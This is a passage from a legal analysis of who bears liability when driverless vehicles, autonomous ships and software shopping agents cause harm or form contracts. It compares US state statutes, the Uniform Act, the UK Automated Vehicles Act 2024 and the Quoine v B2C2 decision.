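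| Company | A crime by an employee that the law attributes to the company | Often needs one employee with both the conduct and the state of mind, and a company cannot go to prison |

The remote driver is the easiest to charge, because this person does what the statute describes, only from outside the vehicle. The engineer or manager is harder to charge but probably matters more, since the worst decisions about a fleet are likely to be made in an office. Suppose a company's safety committee learns that its cars have driven into closed lanes six times, lets them continue, and a car kills a road worker a week later. The committee's minutes would be the best evidence that somebody knew of the risk. Prosecutions that rely on such minutes could also lead companies to write less down, which would make the next fault harder to find.

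In California, vehicular manslaughter applies to killing someone while driving a vehicle, and a manager who approved a software release was not driving. The general offence of involuntary manslaughter covers other careless acts but excludes those committed "in the driving of a vehicle". A defence lawyer could argue that neither offence applies, because the death arose from driving but the manager did not drive. The prosecutor would answer that the careless act was approving the release, which took place in an office. This is the better reading, but legislators wrote the exclusion assuming that the driver would be the person to charge.

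Making the software a legal person, as in Tennessee's vehicle code, does not help prosecutors, because they could not show that it meant to harm anybody. Mixon describes a Utah statute that does the opposite, forbidding any government body to recognise an AI as a legal person. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged the statute, arguing that a legislature cannot decide in advance what courts may recognise.

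### Whether a deeming clause moves liability for damages

Mixon compares the present problem with England's experience of early railways. English law once let coroners' juries declare an object that had killed someone forfeit to the Crown. Under an 1808 decision, relatives had no claim of their own for a wrongful death, so when railway accidents multiplied, juries placed enormous values on the locomotives. Parliament ended this practice in 1846 and let families sue the wrongdoer, which in railway cases meant the company.

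In most American states, an injured person can sue the companies behind a driverless car without any special statute. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a law firm's overview, explains that Congress has not enacted a federal liability law for these cars, so ordinary state rules apply. An injured person can claim that a company was negligent, meaning that it owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the harm. A product claim might instead allege a bad design, a faulty part or a failure to warn about conditions the system could not handle. Possible defendants include the carmaker, the developer of the driving system and the remote operator.

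A deeming clause for traffic law leaves these claims available but can make negligence harder to prove. Courts in many states treat a breach of a traffic rule as proof, or at least evidence, of negligence. Suppose a driverless taxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist. If the fleet company is the operator, the cyclist can use the violation to prove most of the claim. If the clause deems the system the operator, the company can reply that it broke no traffic rule. The cyclist then has to show that the company itself was at fault, for example by sending out a car whose software it knew was unreliable at that junction.

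A legislature can stop the traffic definition from applying in the civil case by including a word such as Texas's former "solely", or it can write a separate rule on damages, as Tennessee and Utah did. California's notice is designed to have little effect on a lawsuit. It creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, so the cyclist would still need the officer's testimony or the car's data to prove what happened.

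Compensation also depends on whether the defendant can pay. Greenberg Traurig reports that California, Nevada and Arizona require more than $5 million of insurance for driverless testing. The cyclist suing a fleet company is therefore likely to have more trouble proving the case than collecting the award.

### A human driver's duty of care for a computer

To address the problem of proof, William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, propose holding a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach. The cyclist would then need to show only that a careful human would have stopped at the light, without having to find the fault in the software or suggest a better design.

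The proposal could make small claims much cheaper to prove. A product claim may require experts to examine software and sensor records that the manufacturer holds, and lawyers won't pay for that when the claim is for a broken wrist or a damaged parked car. Negligence claims against human drivers are cheap to prove because jurors know how people drive. Under the proposal, a small claim against a robotaxi company would cost about as much to prove as one against a human driver.

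Comparing an autonomous car with a human driver can be difficult. After a collision in Santa Monica, Waymo told the Miami Herald that its car had braked hard and greatly reduced the speed of the impact. A human might have braked later, but a careful one might also have noticed the danger earlier and already been driving more slowly. A jury applying the human standard would have to consider the car's whole approach to the collision, including how it drove before it braked.

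The human standard could also be too low for a car that has sensors facing every direction and does not get tired. If such a car fails to avoid a crash that its sensors made easy to avoid, the manufacturer could argue that no human would have done better. Product liability would still be useful in that case, so the human standard works best as a minimum alongside it. Greenberg Traurig notes that scholars have debated a "reasonable computer driver" test and that some courts have begun to address the question, but that legislatures have not adopted the test.

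Missouri's legislature considered similar rules in 2026. The House committee versions of bills 2069 and 2208 would have assigned liability for product defects in autonomous vehicles and for negligence in their operation, which the bills as introduced did not do. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), its testimony to a Senate committee on 6 April, opposed the change. The foundation's earlier policy brief recommended exempting driverless cars from various duties.

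The testimony mainly argues that lawmakers should wait for litigation to reveal specific gaps. Judges developed the law of negligence and defective products case by case and can probably extend it to driving systems, and the testimony finds no evidence so far that existing standards are inadequate. It also quotes Smith's 2017 advice to separate liability that is too high from liability that is merely uncertain, and to distinguish reducing the cost of injuries from shifting it to somebody else.

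That advice supports caution about the Missouri bills, since a statute that assigns liability for "negligence in operation" may produce years of argument over what "operation" means. The evidence for waiting is less persuasive, because small claims that nobody can afford to bring never reach a court, and so an absence of adverse rulings would be expected whether the existing law works well or badly. According to the testimony, dozens of states have also allowed automated driving and rejected special liability rules. But Tennessee had adopted a special rule in 2017, and Utah's capped claims against owners took effect a month after the testimony.

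The Reason Foundation also cites a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles than for human drivers. Even allowing for Waymo's part in the research, differences that large are a good reason to allow the cars on the road, but they have little bearing on the liability rule. If driverless cars injure far fewer people, a manufacturer can more easily afford to compensate each of them, and an injured person still has the same difficulty proving a claim.

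### When a remote assistant makes the mistake

Koopman is concerned that remote assistants may make decisions on which safety depends, even though they are not driving. SB 1246 defines a remote driver as a person who steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal when the car meets a situation it cannot manage. If an assistant wrongly tells a car that a closed lane is open, the software steers, but it is acting on a human error.

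The Assembly committee reported that Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, though it was unclear how many of the cars were running at once. The committee compared this with research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that a person supervises best with five to seven vehicles. Supervisors in that study who had only three tended to interfere with normal driving. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's assistants mostly wait for a car to request help, whereas the study's supervisors watched vehicles continuously. The two jobs become more similar in a blackout, when hundreds of cars may request help at once.

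The ordinary law of damages deals fairly well with mistakes by remote assistants. An employer generally pays for its employees' carelessness at work, so an injured person can sue the fleet company without having to prove that the assistant was driving. The claim is harder if the assistant works for a contractor, and harder still if the contractor is abroad. Traffic and criminal law fit less well, because a person who only gives advice may not break any rule written for drivers.

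The June version of California's SB 1246 required remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. It also required at least one assistant or remote driver for every five passenger vehicles. A committee objected that assistants do not drive and that the licence rule would exclude Americans who live in other states. The final act drops the ratio and applies the location and licence rules only to remote drivers. Its opening findings still say that anyone "providing remote input" to a moving car must be in the United States, but no operative section requires this of assistants.

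## Naming one responsible company: the Uniform Act, the British Act and the ship code

If a state law names the driving system as the operator, the company behind the system can argue that the company was not driving. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019) removes that argument by making a company the driver. State governments appoint the commission's members, who are all lawyers, to draft laws that any state may adopt. Bryant Walker Smith prepared the drafts of this act as the committee's reporter.

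### How a company becomes the driver

A company starts the process by declaring to the state's motor vehicle agency that it is an "automated-driving provider". It qualifies if it has taken a substantial part in developing an automated driving system, has sent NHTSA a safety self-assessment of the system, or is registered with NHTSA as a maker of vehicles or vehicle equipment. ATPRC's summary for Alabama, however, treats the first condition as compulsory.

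The company must state under penalty of perjury that it qualifies, that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities, and that "sufficient evidence" shows its cars can follow the state's rules of the road. It must also irrevocably appoint the agency to accept legal papers on its behalf. An injured cyclist can therefore serve a claim on the company through the agency, whereas a clause naming only software would leave the cyclist with nowhere to serve it. The agency can investigate the company at the company's expense, and can refuse or withdraw recognition at any time.

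The provider next designates particular cars by notifying the agency, so that their owners can register them. The agency may not register an automated car, or renew its registration, unless a provider has designated it, and this requirement gives the act its force. The commission expected the requirement to lead companies to become providers, since few people would buy a car that they could not use on the road. The owner and the provider can be different. A carmaker might be the provider for cars it has sold to private buyers, while a start-up that converts ordinary cars into taxis might be both owner and provider.

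Whenever a designated car drives itself, the provider is its "exclusive driver". The drafters changed "drive", "driver", "operate" and "operator" together, which avoided the incomplete amendment in Georgia and the mismatch between noun and verb in Texas. Because the provider is the "exclusive" driver, an officer cannot treat the owner or a passenger as a second driver. When a human drives the car, the state's ordinary definitions apply.

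The provider does not need a driving licence, and neither does a passenger whose car can complete the whole trip and reach a safe stop without help. A car that can drive itself only on freeways still needs a licensed human, because stopping on the shoulder at the end of the freeway does not complete the trip.

### Reasonable steps and responsibility for violations

Section 9 requires a provider to "take reasonable steps to comply" with the rules of the road and makes it responsible for any violation that a designated car commits while driving itself. The first rule covers how the company prepares its cars. The company does not break the law merely by releasing software that lets a car cross a double yellow line when safety requires it. Under the second rule, if the car speeds, the provider gets the ticket, however careful its engineers were.

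The first rule caused disagreement in Washington State, where two representatives introduced the act as House Bill 2470 in 2020 at the commission's request. The Washington State AV Work Group's *Feedback of the AV Safety Subcommittee on HB2470 language* records that some members wanted "shall comply" instead, because a driver either obeys the law or does not. Others replied that a car sometimes has to cross a yellow line to pass a disabled vehicle. The choice matters less than the disagreement suggests, because the provider gets the ticket under the second rule with either wording. "Shall comply" would mainly put a company at risk for releasing software that could break a rule, even if no car had yet broken one.

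### Reading the rest of the vehicle code

The act also requires courts and officials to interpret the state's vehicle code so that it accommodates automated vehicles and keeps the roads at least as safe as before. This rule covers provisions that the drafters did not examine.

Texas's catch-all for driverless trucks could remove a brake inspection altogether if a court held that the inspection rule applied only to human drivers. Under the Uniform Act's catch-all, the court can instead let the company send a mechanic, which accommodates the truck and keeps the safety check. The Uniform Act's instruction is less useful when a rule cannot serve both aims, because it does not rank them.

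Crash duties work fairly well under this scheme. The provider is the driver, so it must do whatever the state requires of a driver after a collision, including helping the injured. It remains the driver after a crash because only a human can end "automated operation", which can continue even when the car has broken down. The provider would therefore have to call an ambulance, which Florida's exemption excuses it from doing.

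The weakness is again the word "exclusive", because an owner sitting unhurt in the driving seat is not the driver and has no driver's duty to help. The Law Commission of England and Wales had tentatively proposed that the human in the car should keep the duties about roadworthiness, child restraints and conduct after a crash. The American drafters called this thoughtful, but feared it would blur the division between human and automated driving. Their division is easier to apply, but it can place a physical duty on a distant company and release the only person near enough to perform it.

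### Why one definition was not enough

The drafting committee considered writing a separate code for automated vehicles, writing a model code for all vehicles and then adapting it, or mapping each state's existing code onto automated driving. It found the first two "impractical if not undesirable" and chose the third, which it called a hybrid. State codes differ in structure as well as content, and the organisation behind their last shared model, the Uniform Vehicle Code, no longer exists.

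Even after making a company the driver, the committee had to write special clauses. An automated car is not "unattended" merely because nobody is in or near it, unless it is unregistered, endangers the public or unreasonably obstructs others. An optional clause removes fixed minimum following distances, which may be too long for a system that reacts faster than a human, but keeps the general duty to follow at a reasonable distance.

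Another optional clause provides that a child, an incapacitated person or an animal is not "attended" just because the car is driving itself. This clause is useful because the definition makes a company the car's legal driver. Without it, a parent who sent a toddler across town alone could argue that the company was attending the child.

Section 8 also provides that an automated vehicle "must be properly maintained" but, as the official comment concedes, does not identify who must maintain it. Section 9 forbids a person to operate an automated car that is badly maintained or uninsured. Suppose a private owner lets the insurance lapse and sends the car to collect a friend. The only operator on that trip is the provider, here the carmaker, so on a literal reading the carmaker has broken the law because the owner let the insurance lapse. Washington's drafters fixed part of this problem. According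 to the Washington State House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis HB 2470* (2020), an owner who knowingly permitted a badly maintained car to be driven would also commit an infraction.

Adapting the uniform text to Washington's code also damaged the clause that exempts automated cars from the rules on abandoned vehicles. The uniform clause does not protect an empty car that endangers or obstructs others, but Washington's version, as the subcommittee quoted it, required only that the car be under automated operation and lawfully permitted in the state. The subcommittee objected that a driverless car with a flat tyre on a freeway is as abandoned as any other. Under the uniform definition, that car would remain under automated operation until a human intervened, so the exemption could protect it for as long as it sat there.

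### When the provider stops being the driver

The Uniform Act does not cover remote driving. Suppose a robotaxi's software fails, and an employee in a control room takes over and steers the car through a red light. According to the official comments, even a remote human who works for the provider can end automated operation. The employee then becomes the driver under the state's ordinary definition, and the company stops being the driver just after its software has failed. An injured person could still sue the company for its employee's carelessness, but the ticket would go to the employee. The Washington subcommittee raised almost the same case and suggested that the remote operator should be responsible for the driving and the owner for the equipment.

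Under the Uniform Act, automated operation ends only through a command or another deliberate act, so if a Level 3 car asks a sleeping human to take over, the provider remains the driver. It is harder to say who is driving when a passenger sees the car heading for a barrier, grabs the wheel and hits a cyclist. Read literally, the Act makes the passenger the driver at the moment of impact. The Act itself has no exception for this case, but its comments suggest that a court might treat automated operation as continuing until the danger has passed, come about or become worse, if the human acted reasonably.

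Several members of the Washington subcommittee, like the National Academies auditors, doubted that an officer could tell whether the system was on. Another comment assumed that the human in a Level 3 car would get the ticket whether or not the system was engaged, which is the reverse of what the bill provided. If advisers on road safety misread the rule, some patrol officers probably would too.

When a provider dissolves, its designations end, and the agency may no longer maintain the cars' registrations. An owner can seek a temporary registration for human driving or swear that the car can no longer drive itself, but neither option helps somebody whose car has no steering wheel. A provider still in business can cause the same result by giving notice that it is withdrawing from a car, so a manufacturer could take an old model off the road by ending its support. The commission left each agency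 to decide whether owners should get advance warning.

If the provider dissolves, the Uniform Act stops the owner from using the vehicle in automated mode. Tickets for earlier violations may go unpaid, because a dissolved company cannot pay them and the act does not expressly require a provider to show that it has money. An agency could treat financial strength as part of being "capable" of the role, but a cautious drafter would have made that requirement explicit.

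The gate also has no effect on cars visiting from other states. If a car's home state has a substantially similar law, its provider there is also its driver in the host state. Otherwise the car has no provider, and the host state must use its old definitions, under which an occupant, the owner or the manufacturer might each be liable. The mother's car from North Carolina would therefore raise the same questions in a state with the Uniform Act as in one without it.

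### Why the states did not adopt it

No state appears to have enacted the Uniform Act. HB 2470 had its committee hearing on 10 February 2020 and did not pass.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the Uniform Act a very positive step in *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, but advised states to wait for two corrections. It objected mainly that a car-rental company could not qualify as a provider if it bought automated cars without helping to develop them, and that the act would effectively prohibit such a business.

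A fleet owner does not have to be the provider, so that overstates the problem. The manufacturer can take that role while the rental company registers the cars, just as with a private buyer. The restriction would cause harm if the manufacturer withdrew, because a rental company willing to take over as legal driver might not qualify, and its fleet would then lose its registration. The commission listed fleet operators and insurers among possible providers, but some of them would struggle to meet any of the three tests.

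The institute also wanted the act to stop cities from writing their own rules for automated cars. The institute suspected that the commission had avoided the subject because it was contentious. According to ATPRC, at least four states had limited local powers in different ways by 2021.

The Washington subcommittee's more basic complaint was that the bill let the licensing department register automated cars but gave it no criteria for judging whether they drove safely, beyond the company's own assurances. The agency can demand evidence, but the act does not define how much is enough, and federal regulators had no performance standard that it could use. Registration therefore identifies who is responsible for a car much better than it tests how the car drives.

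These objections probably mattered less than timing. ATPRC counted 38 states and the District of Columbia with their own laws or executive orders on automated vehicles by May 2021. A state that had already chosen the system or the owner as operator would have had to reverse that choice to adopt the act. Washington had no such definition, but the subcommittee saw no urgency because it expected widespread Level 4 service to be at least three to five years away. Cars were still being tested, and the act does not cover testing.

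The act also offers little to the first state that adopts it. The rule on visiting cars becomes valuable only when neighbouring states have similar laws, while the registration requirement applies to the state's own residents immediately. Meanwhile, companies could run driverless cars in Arizona, Florida or Texas without becoming the cars' exclusive driver. States have continued to write their own rules. Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules in place* (2025) counts 67 bills in 25 states that year, and reports that much of the legislation adds new definitions to existing law.

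### Britain divides the driver's duties

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) also requires authorisation, but the Secretary of State must first judge that the car can travel "safely and legally" with no human controlling it or watching the road. The act defines a car as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This makes it clearer than "reasonable steps" does that no system will obey every rule. Safety is judged using a statement of principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved that statement.

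Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains good financial standing as having enough money to update the software throughout the car's life and to pay any penalties. This requirement addresses the risk of provider insolvency better than the Uniform Act does, although a company that was sound when authorised can still fail later.

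The government can also license an operator for trips with nobody ready to drive. The operator must detect and respond to problems on the journey. The department's examples include faults in the car, passengers in difficulty and emergencies. One company could hold both roles, or a manufacturer could be the entity and a taxi firm the operator.

Neither company becomes the driver, so neither automatically inherits the duties that older statutes place on drivers. An American provider owes even a driver's duty that the drafters overlooked, because it is the driver, but a British operator owes such a duty only if the new regulations, or an older rule that already applies to companies, impose it. If an authorised car runs a red light, the government can change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The act also provides for compliance notices, orders to put matters right and fines, and prosecutors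 can charge a company that misleads the regulator about safety. This resembles California's control of permits more than an American traffic ticket.

### The user-in-charge

The Uniform Act transfers all of a driver's duties to the company during automated operation. The British Act takes almost the opposite approach, leaving the duties with the human in the driving seat and removing the ones about driving. Sections 46 to 49 create the "user-in-charge", an individual who is in the car and in a position to control it but is not doing so. That person is the driver "for the purposes of any enactment", but is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself.

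The user must therefore hold a licence, be sober enough to drive and stay awake. The Department for Transport expects users to be able to watch a built-in screen that switches off when they must take over, but the ban on hand-held phones remains. A user who climbs into the back seat still has these duties until somebody else takes charge or the system is off.

The immunity has four exceptions. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or a parking offence if the user chose to leave the car where it stood. It does not protect a user who has tampered with the car, or knows that somebody else has, so that the system runs outside its authorised conditions. The fourth exception applies after a "transition demand", the car's signal for the user to take over within a set time. Once that time runs out, the user is liable for the driving even if nobody is steering, unless the offence results from the car's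 failure to respond safely if the user does not take over.

The act does not fix the length of the transition period, though a user's immunity can depend on it. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, and the department has asked whether Britain should have a similar figure. A user who claims immunity must prove that the period had not ended. A user who instead argues that the car failed to cope need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. In both cases, the car's records will probably be the best evidence.

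The two acts divide the most common situations as follows, assuming a car that is driving itself with a human in the driving seat.

| Event | Uniform Act | British Act |
|---|---|---|
| The car runs a red light | Provider gets the ticket | User is immune; the government may penalise the self-driving entity |
| The human sleeps through a request to take over | Provider is still the driver | User is liable once the period ends, unless the car fails to cope safely |
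| The human has been drinking | Provider is the only driver, though a state law on "physical control" might still reach the human | User is liable as driver |
| Somebody must leave a name after a crash | Provider | User |

The British rule on users who fall asleep gives people a reason to stay alert, while the American rule gives the company a reason to build a car that can cope with a user who is not alert. Britain also requires such a car as a condition of authorisation, so its approach, as written, protects the public better. But it is harsher on the user, who may be prosecuted for missing a warning while doing something the law allowed.

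### A power to repair old statutes

Parliament expected its definition to fit some older laws badly. Section 50 lets the Secretary of State change or clarify by regulation how an existing traffic law applies to a user-in-charge, and amend the old text if necessary. The Department for Transport gives the example of allowing users to do things that drivers may not. A minister can therefore make clause-by-clause amendments when needed, without another act of Parliament.

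The power covers only laws made by the end of the parliamentary session in which the 2024 act passed. For later laws, section 51 requires courts to read a new statute as subject to the user-in-charge rules unless it clearly shows a different intention. If drafters overlook automated cars in a later statute, the omission will therefore do less harm than it would in most American states.

But section 50 applies only to users-in-charge, so it does not let the minister decide who must perform a driver's old duties when the car is empty, which is the harder case. Parliament dealt with some of those duties elsewhere in the act. According to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), section 83 disapplies taxi, private-hire and bus legislation for services that hold a new permit, and schedules to the act amend several older statutes directly. Like the American drafters, Parliament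 combined the two approaches.

### British progress by late 2026

Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The government published ten draft safety principles in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. Until Parliament approves a final version, the minister cannot authorise a car under the act, so nobody can be a user-in-charge or claim the immunity.

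Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the passenger permit rules took effect on 15 May 2026 and that applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later. Rules that reserve words such as "driverless" and "self-driving" for the marketing of vehicles that are authorised or officially listed follow in January 2027.

London's first robotaxi service did not use the new permits. Uber and the British company Wayve celebrated its launch on 3 September 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars run under private-hire licences, which require a human driver. The old licensing law still assumes a human driver, and a company can operate without one only by obtaining one of the new permits. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames the delay on technical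 trouble and infighting at Transport for London, the city's transport authority, and on a power struggle at City Hall.

Parliament gave local government a say over autonomous vehicle services, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted American states to prevent. The national government issues the permits, but a service in London also needs Transport for London's consent. A company that satisfies the government may therefore still have to wait for Transport for London, and the service cannot run until both approve. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that Transport for London had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date for it. The committee wants Transport for London to issue the permits itself.

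### One code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, began with the clause-by-clause method. Between 2018 and 2021 its Maritime Safety Committee organised a review of the safety treaties. Reviewers considered whether each provision would prevent an autonomous ship from operating, needed clarification or could stay as it was. They did this for four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with automated support to one that makes its own decisions. They then considered whether to reinterpret the provision, amend it or write something new.

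The treaties assume in many places that humans operate the ship. The collision regulations, for example, require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". The reviewers kept finding the same few questions to settle in different treaties: who is the "master", the "crew" or the "responsible person" when nobody is aboard, and whether someone who controls a ship from an office on land counts as a seafarer.

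The committee concluded that amending each treaty separately could produce inconsistent answers and confuse the rules for ordinary ships. It preferred a single new code for autonomous ships that would set goals instead of prescribing equipment. The long review identified the questions that the code had to answer. The American drafters had rejected a separate code for cars, but they were dealing with fifty different vehicle codes, while the shipping treaties come from one organisation.

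The code's drafters also chose a different responsible party, agreeing that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who need not be aboard but must be able to intervene. Shipping law already places many duties on the master, so keeping a human in that role preserves them without a deeming clause. But they also accepted that one person might, under certain conditions, be master of several ships at once. If two of those ships need help at the same time, their master will be in much the same position as the employee who switched on forty taxis in Florida.

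Under the timetable the committee set in June 2025, the code was to start as voluntary in May 2026. Governments would use it for a few years and adopt a binding version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Until then, a country that wants to let a cargo ship sail without a crew must find an exemption or accepted equivalent for each requirement in the existing treaties.

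## Contracts made by software

In 1999, the commission that later drafted the 2019 act on automated vehicles wrote a general rule for contracts made by software. Its *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, issued under the commission's older name, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, settles whether a computer program can make a contract and whom that contract binds. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's commentary *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

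### One rule in place of thousands of amendments

The drafters faced much the same choice as the vehicle-code auditors. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep their cancelled cheques, which made it hard for banks to stop handling paper. The commission wrote one sentence under which an electronic record of the front and back of a cheque satisfies all of these laws, rather than proposing to amend each one.

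The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. A party therefore cannot escape the contract by arguing that no human intended it when the programs made it. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

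Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". The comments add that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, which they treat as a tool. This act's definition of a person covers only individuals, companies and other legal entities, so each party to the contract is always someone a court can order to pay. Tennessee's vehicle code, by contrast, made the driving system a legal person.

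The approach suits contracts better than driving because most contracts require payment or delivery, and a company can do either without a body. Where a transaction needs somebody to be present, the act keeps that requirement. In the drafters' example, a notary may sign electronically but must still be in the room with the buyer.

Congress passed a matching rule in 2000 in the E-SIGN Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define when an action is attributable, so a court has to look elsewhere, usually to state law. In most states the relevant provision is section 9, which, according to its comments, leaves the existing rules of attribution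 unchanged. Both statutes remove an objection to contracts made by machines, but neither contains a full test for attributing a machine's action to a person.

### Whose agent is it, and what may it buy?

The comments to section 9 refer to the person "operating or programing the machine". In the act's examples, such as a carmaker whose computer orders parts when stocks run low, one business does both. With an AI shopping agent, the developer, the deployer and the user may be three different parties. The user is the most likely buyer, because the agent shops for them, but the wording does not exclude the other two.

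It is also unclear how far the user's responsibility extends. If the software is only a tool, the user is responsible for whatever it orders. If a court treats it more like a human agent, the order binds the user only within the agent's authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who may spend up to $100 to send a document overnight. The instruction implies that the assistant may choose the courier without asking, but an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. Software cannot pay, so the loss falls on the user, the seller or the company behind the agent. The sums may be small. In one real case that Riedl and Desai describe, a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

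The 1999 drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. They commented that later programs might learn from experience, and that courts might then read the definition to cover them. On that reading AI agents fall within the act, but the definition does not determine what a user agrees to by giving one a vague instruction. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the legal scholar L.H. Scholz's argument that vague instructions do not show enough intention for a contractual promise. An American seller would answer that the comments require only that the user programmed or used the machine. The seller probably has the stronger argument when the instruction is "buy ten", but a user who said only "keep the office stocked" has better grounds to object to a strange purchase.

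A contract can also be valid when the agent has served someone else's interests. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because its deployer has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Law professor Christina Lee calls the developers of such agents "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no category for them, according to a summary of her work in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 1999 act does not address the problem because it covers the buyer and the seller, but not the company that built the buyer's software.

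### Ten units or a hundred

Suppose a woman needs ten printer cartridges at $20 each. She orders them herself from an online shop but clicks 100, so the bill is $2,000 instead of $200. Section 10 lets an individual undo an order caused by their own error in dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must tell the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. If she uses ten of the cartridges, she probably loses the right to return the other ninety.

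The shop cannot exclude this right in its terms, but it can prevent the right from arising by adding a confirmation screen, which the drafters wanted to encourage. If the buyer saw the total of $2,000 and clicked again, she can rely only on the general law of mistake.

Now suppose she correctly asks her shopping agent for ten, but it emails an order for 100 and a human shopkeeper accepts. Section 10's right to undo the order does not apply, because she made no error and the shopkeeper is not an electronic agent. The official comments limit the right to errors that individuals make and call an electronic agent's mistake a "system error". This rules out the argument that the agent's errors are hers because section 9 makes its acts hers. Unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and the shopkeeper ignored it, her case falls under the law of mistake. A court that followed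 the comments would therefore hold her to the order without letting her undo the agent's mistake.

She may still escape the contract under the principles of mistake that the comments cite, if the shopkeeper had reason to know of the error and she did not bear the risk of it. A shopkeeper who has sold her ten cartridges every spring might well suspect that an order for 100 was a mistake.

If the shop's software accepts the order instead, her position is worse. Section 14 allows the two programs to form a contract. A confirmation screen would not help much, because an agent with the wrong number will probably confirm it. No human at the shop saw the order, so it is hard to show that anyone there had reason to question it.

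| Who makes the error | Who accepts the order | Can she undo it under section 10? | What else could help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She clicks 100 on the shop's site | Shop's software | Yes, if she had no chance to correct it and returns the goods unused | Law of mistake |
| She types 100 when instructing her own agent | Shop's software | Probably not, because she was dealing with her own agent | Law of mistake |
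| Her agent turns 10 into 100 | Human shopkeeper | No, if the court follows the comments | Law of mistake, especially if the shopkeeper had reason to notice |
| Her agent turns 10 into 100 | Shop's software | No, if the court follows the comments | Law of mistake, though no human saw the order |

States have enacted this limit along with the rest of the act. The Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, for example, keeps the word "individual". A legislature could extend the right to errors by an individual's electronic agent, but a shop cannot see what a customer told the agent, so a customer who regretted a purchase could blame the software. The extension would work only if the agent kept a reliable record of its instructions.

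It would also leave the shop to bear the cost of a mistake that the agent's deployer was best placed to prevent. The 1999 drafters gave the party using a machine a reason to build in safeguards. In this example the same reasoning applies to the deployer, who could make the agent check unusual quantities with the user but is not a party to the sale. The user may have a claim against the deployer under their agreement with each other, or a right to a refund under payment rules.

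### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew, a test that is hard to apply when the other side is a program. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading decision on the problem. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept it liquid. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update its own trading program, which could no longer obtain prices from other exchanges. As orders thinned out, the exchange's software calculated that two traders could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

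The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too few orders to work from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers believed they were paying close to the market price and that B2C2 knew or should have known of their mistake. A majority of the court rejected this, holding that the programs had made valid contracts and that the buyers' mistake concerned how the exchange would function rather than the terms of the trades. The majority also refused to consider what the traders would have agreed face to face, because both sides had chosen to trade without reviewing each deal.

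The majority assessed B2C2's knowledge by looking at what its programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the preset price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake. The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set the price partly to keep the program running and mainly to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He had not foreseen the chain of failures, so B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

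American courts do not have to follow the decision, but its test can be applied to the cartridges. The shop's programmer would have no reason to think that only mistaken customers order 100, since offices often do, so the sale would stand. The woman would have a much better case if the shop had written its software to recognise malfunctioning shopping agents and accept their orders before anybody could intervene.

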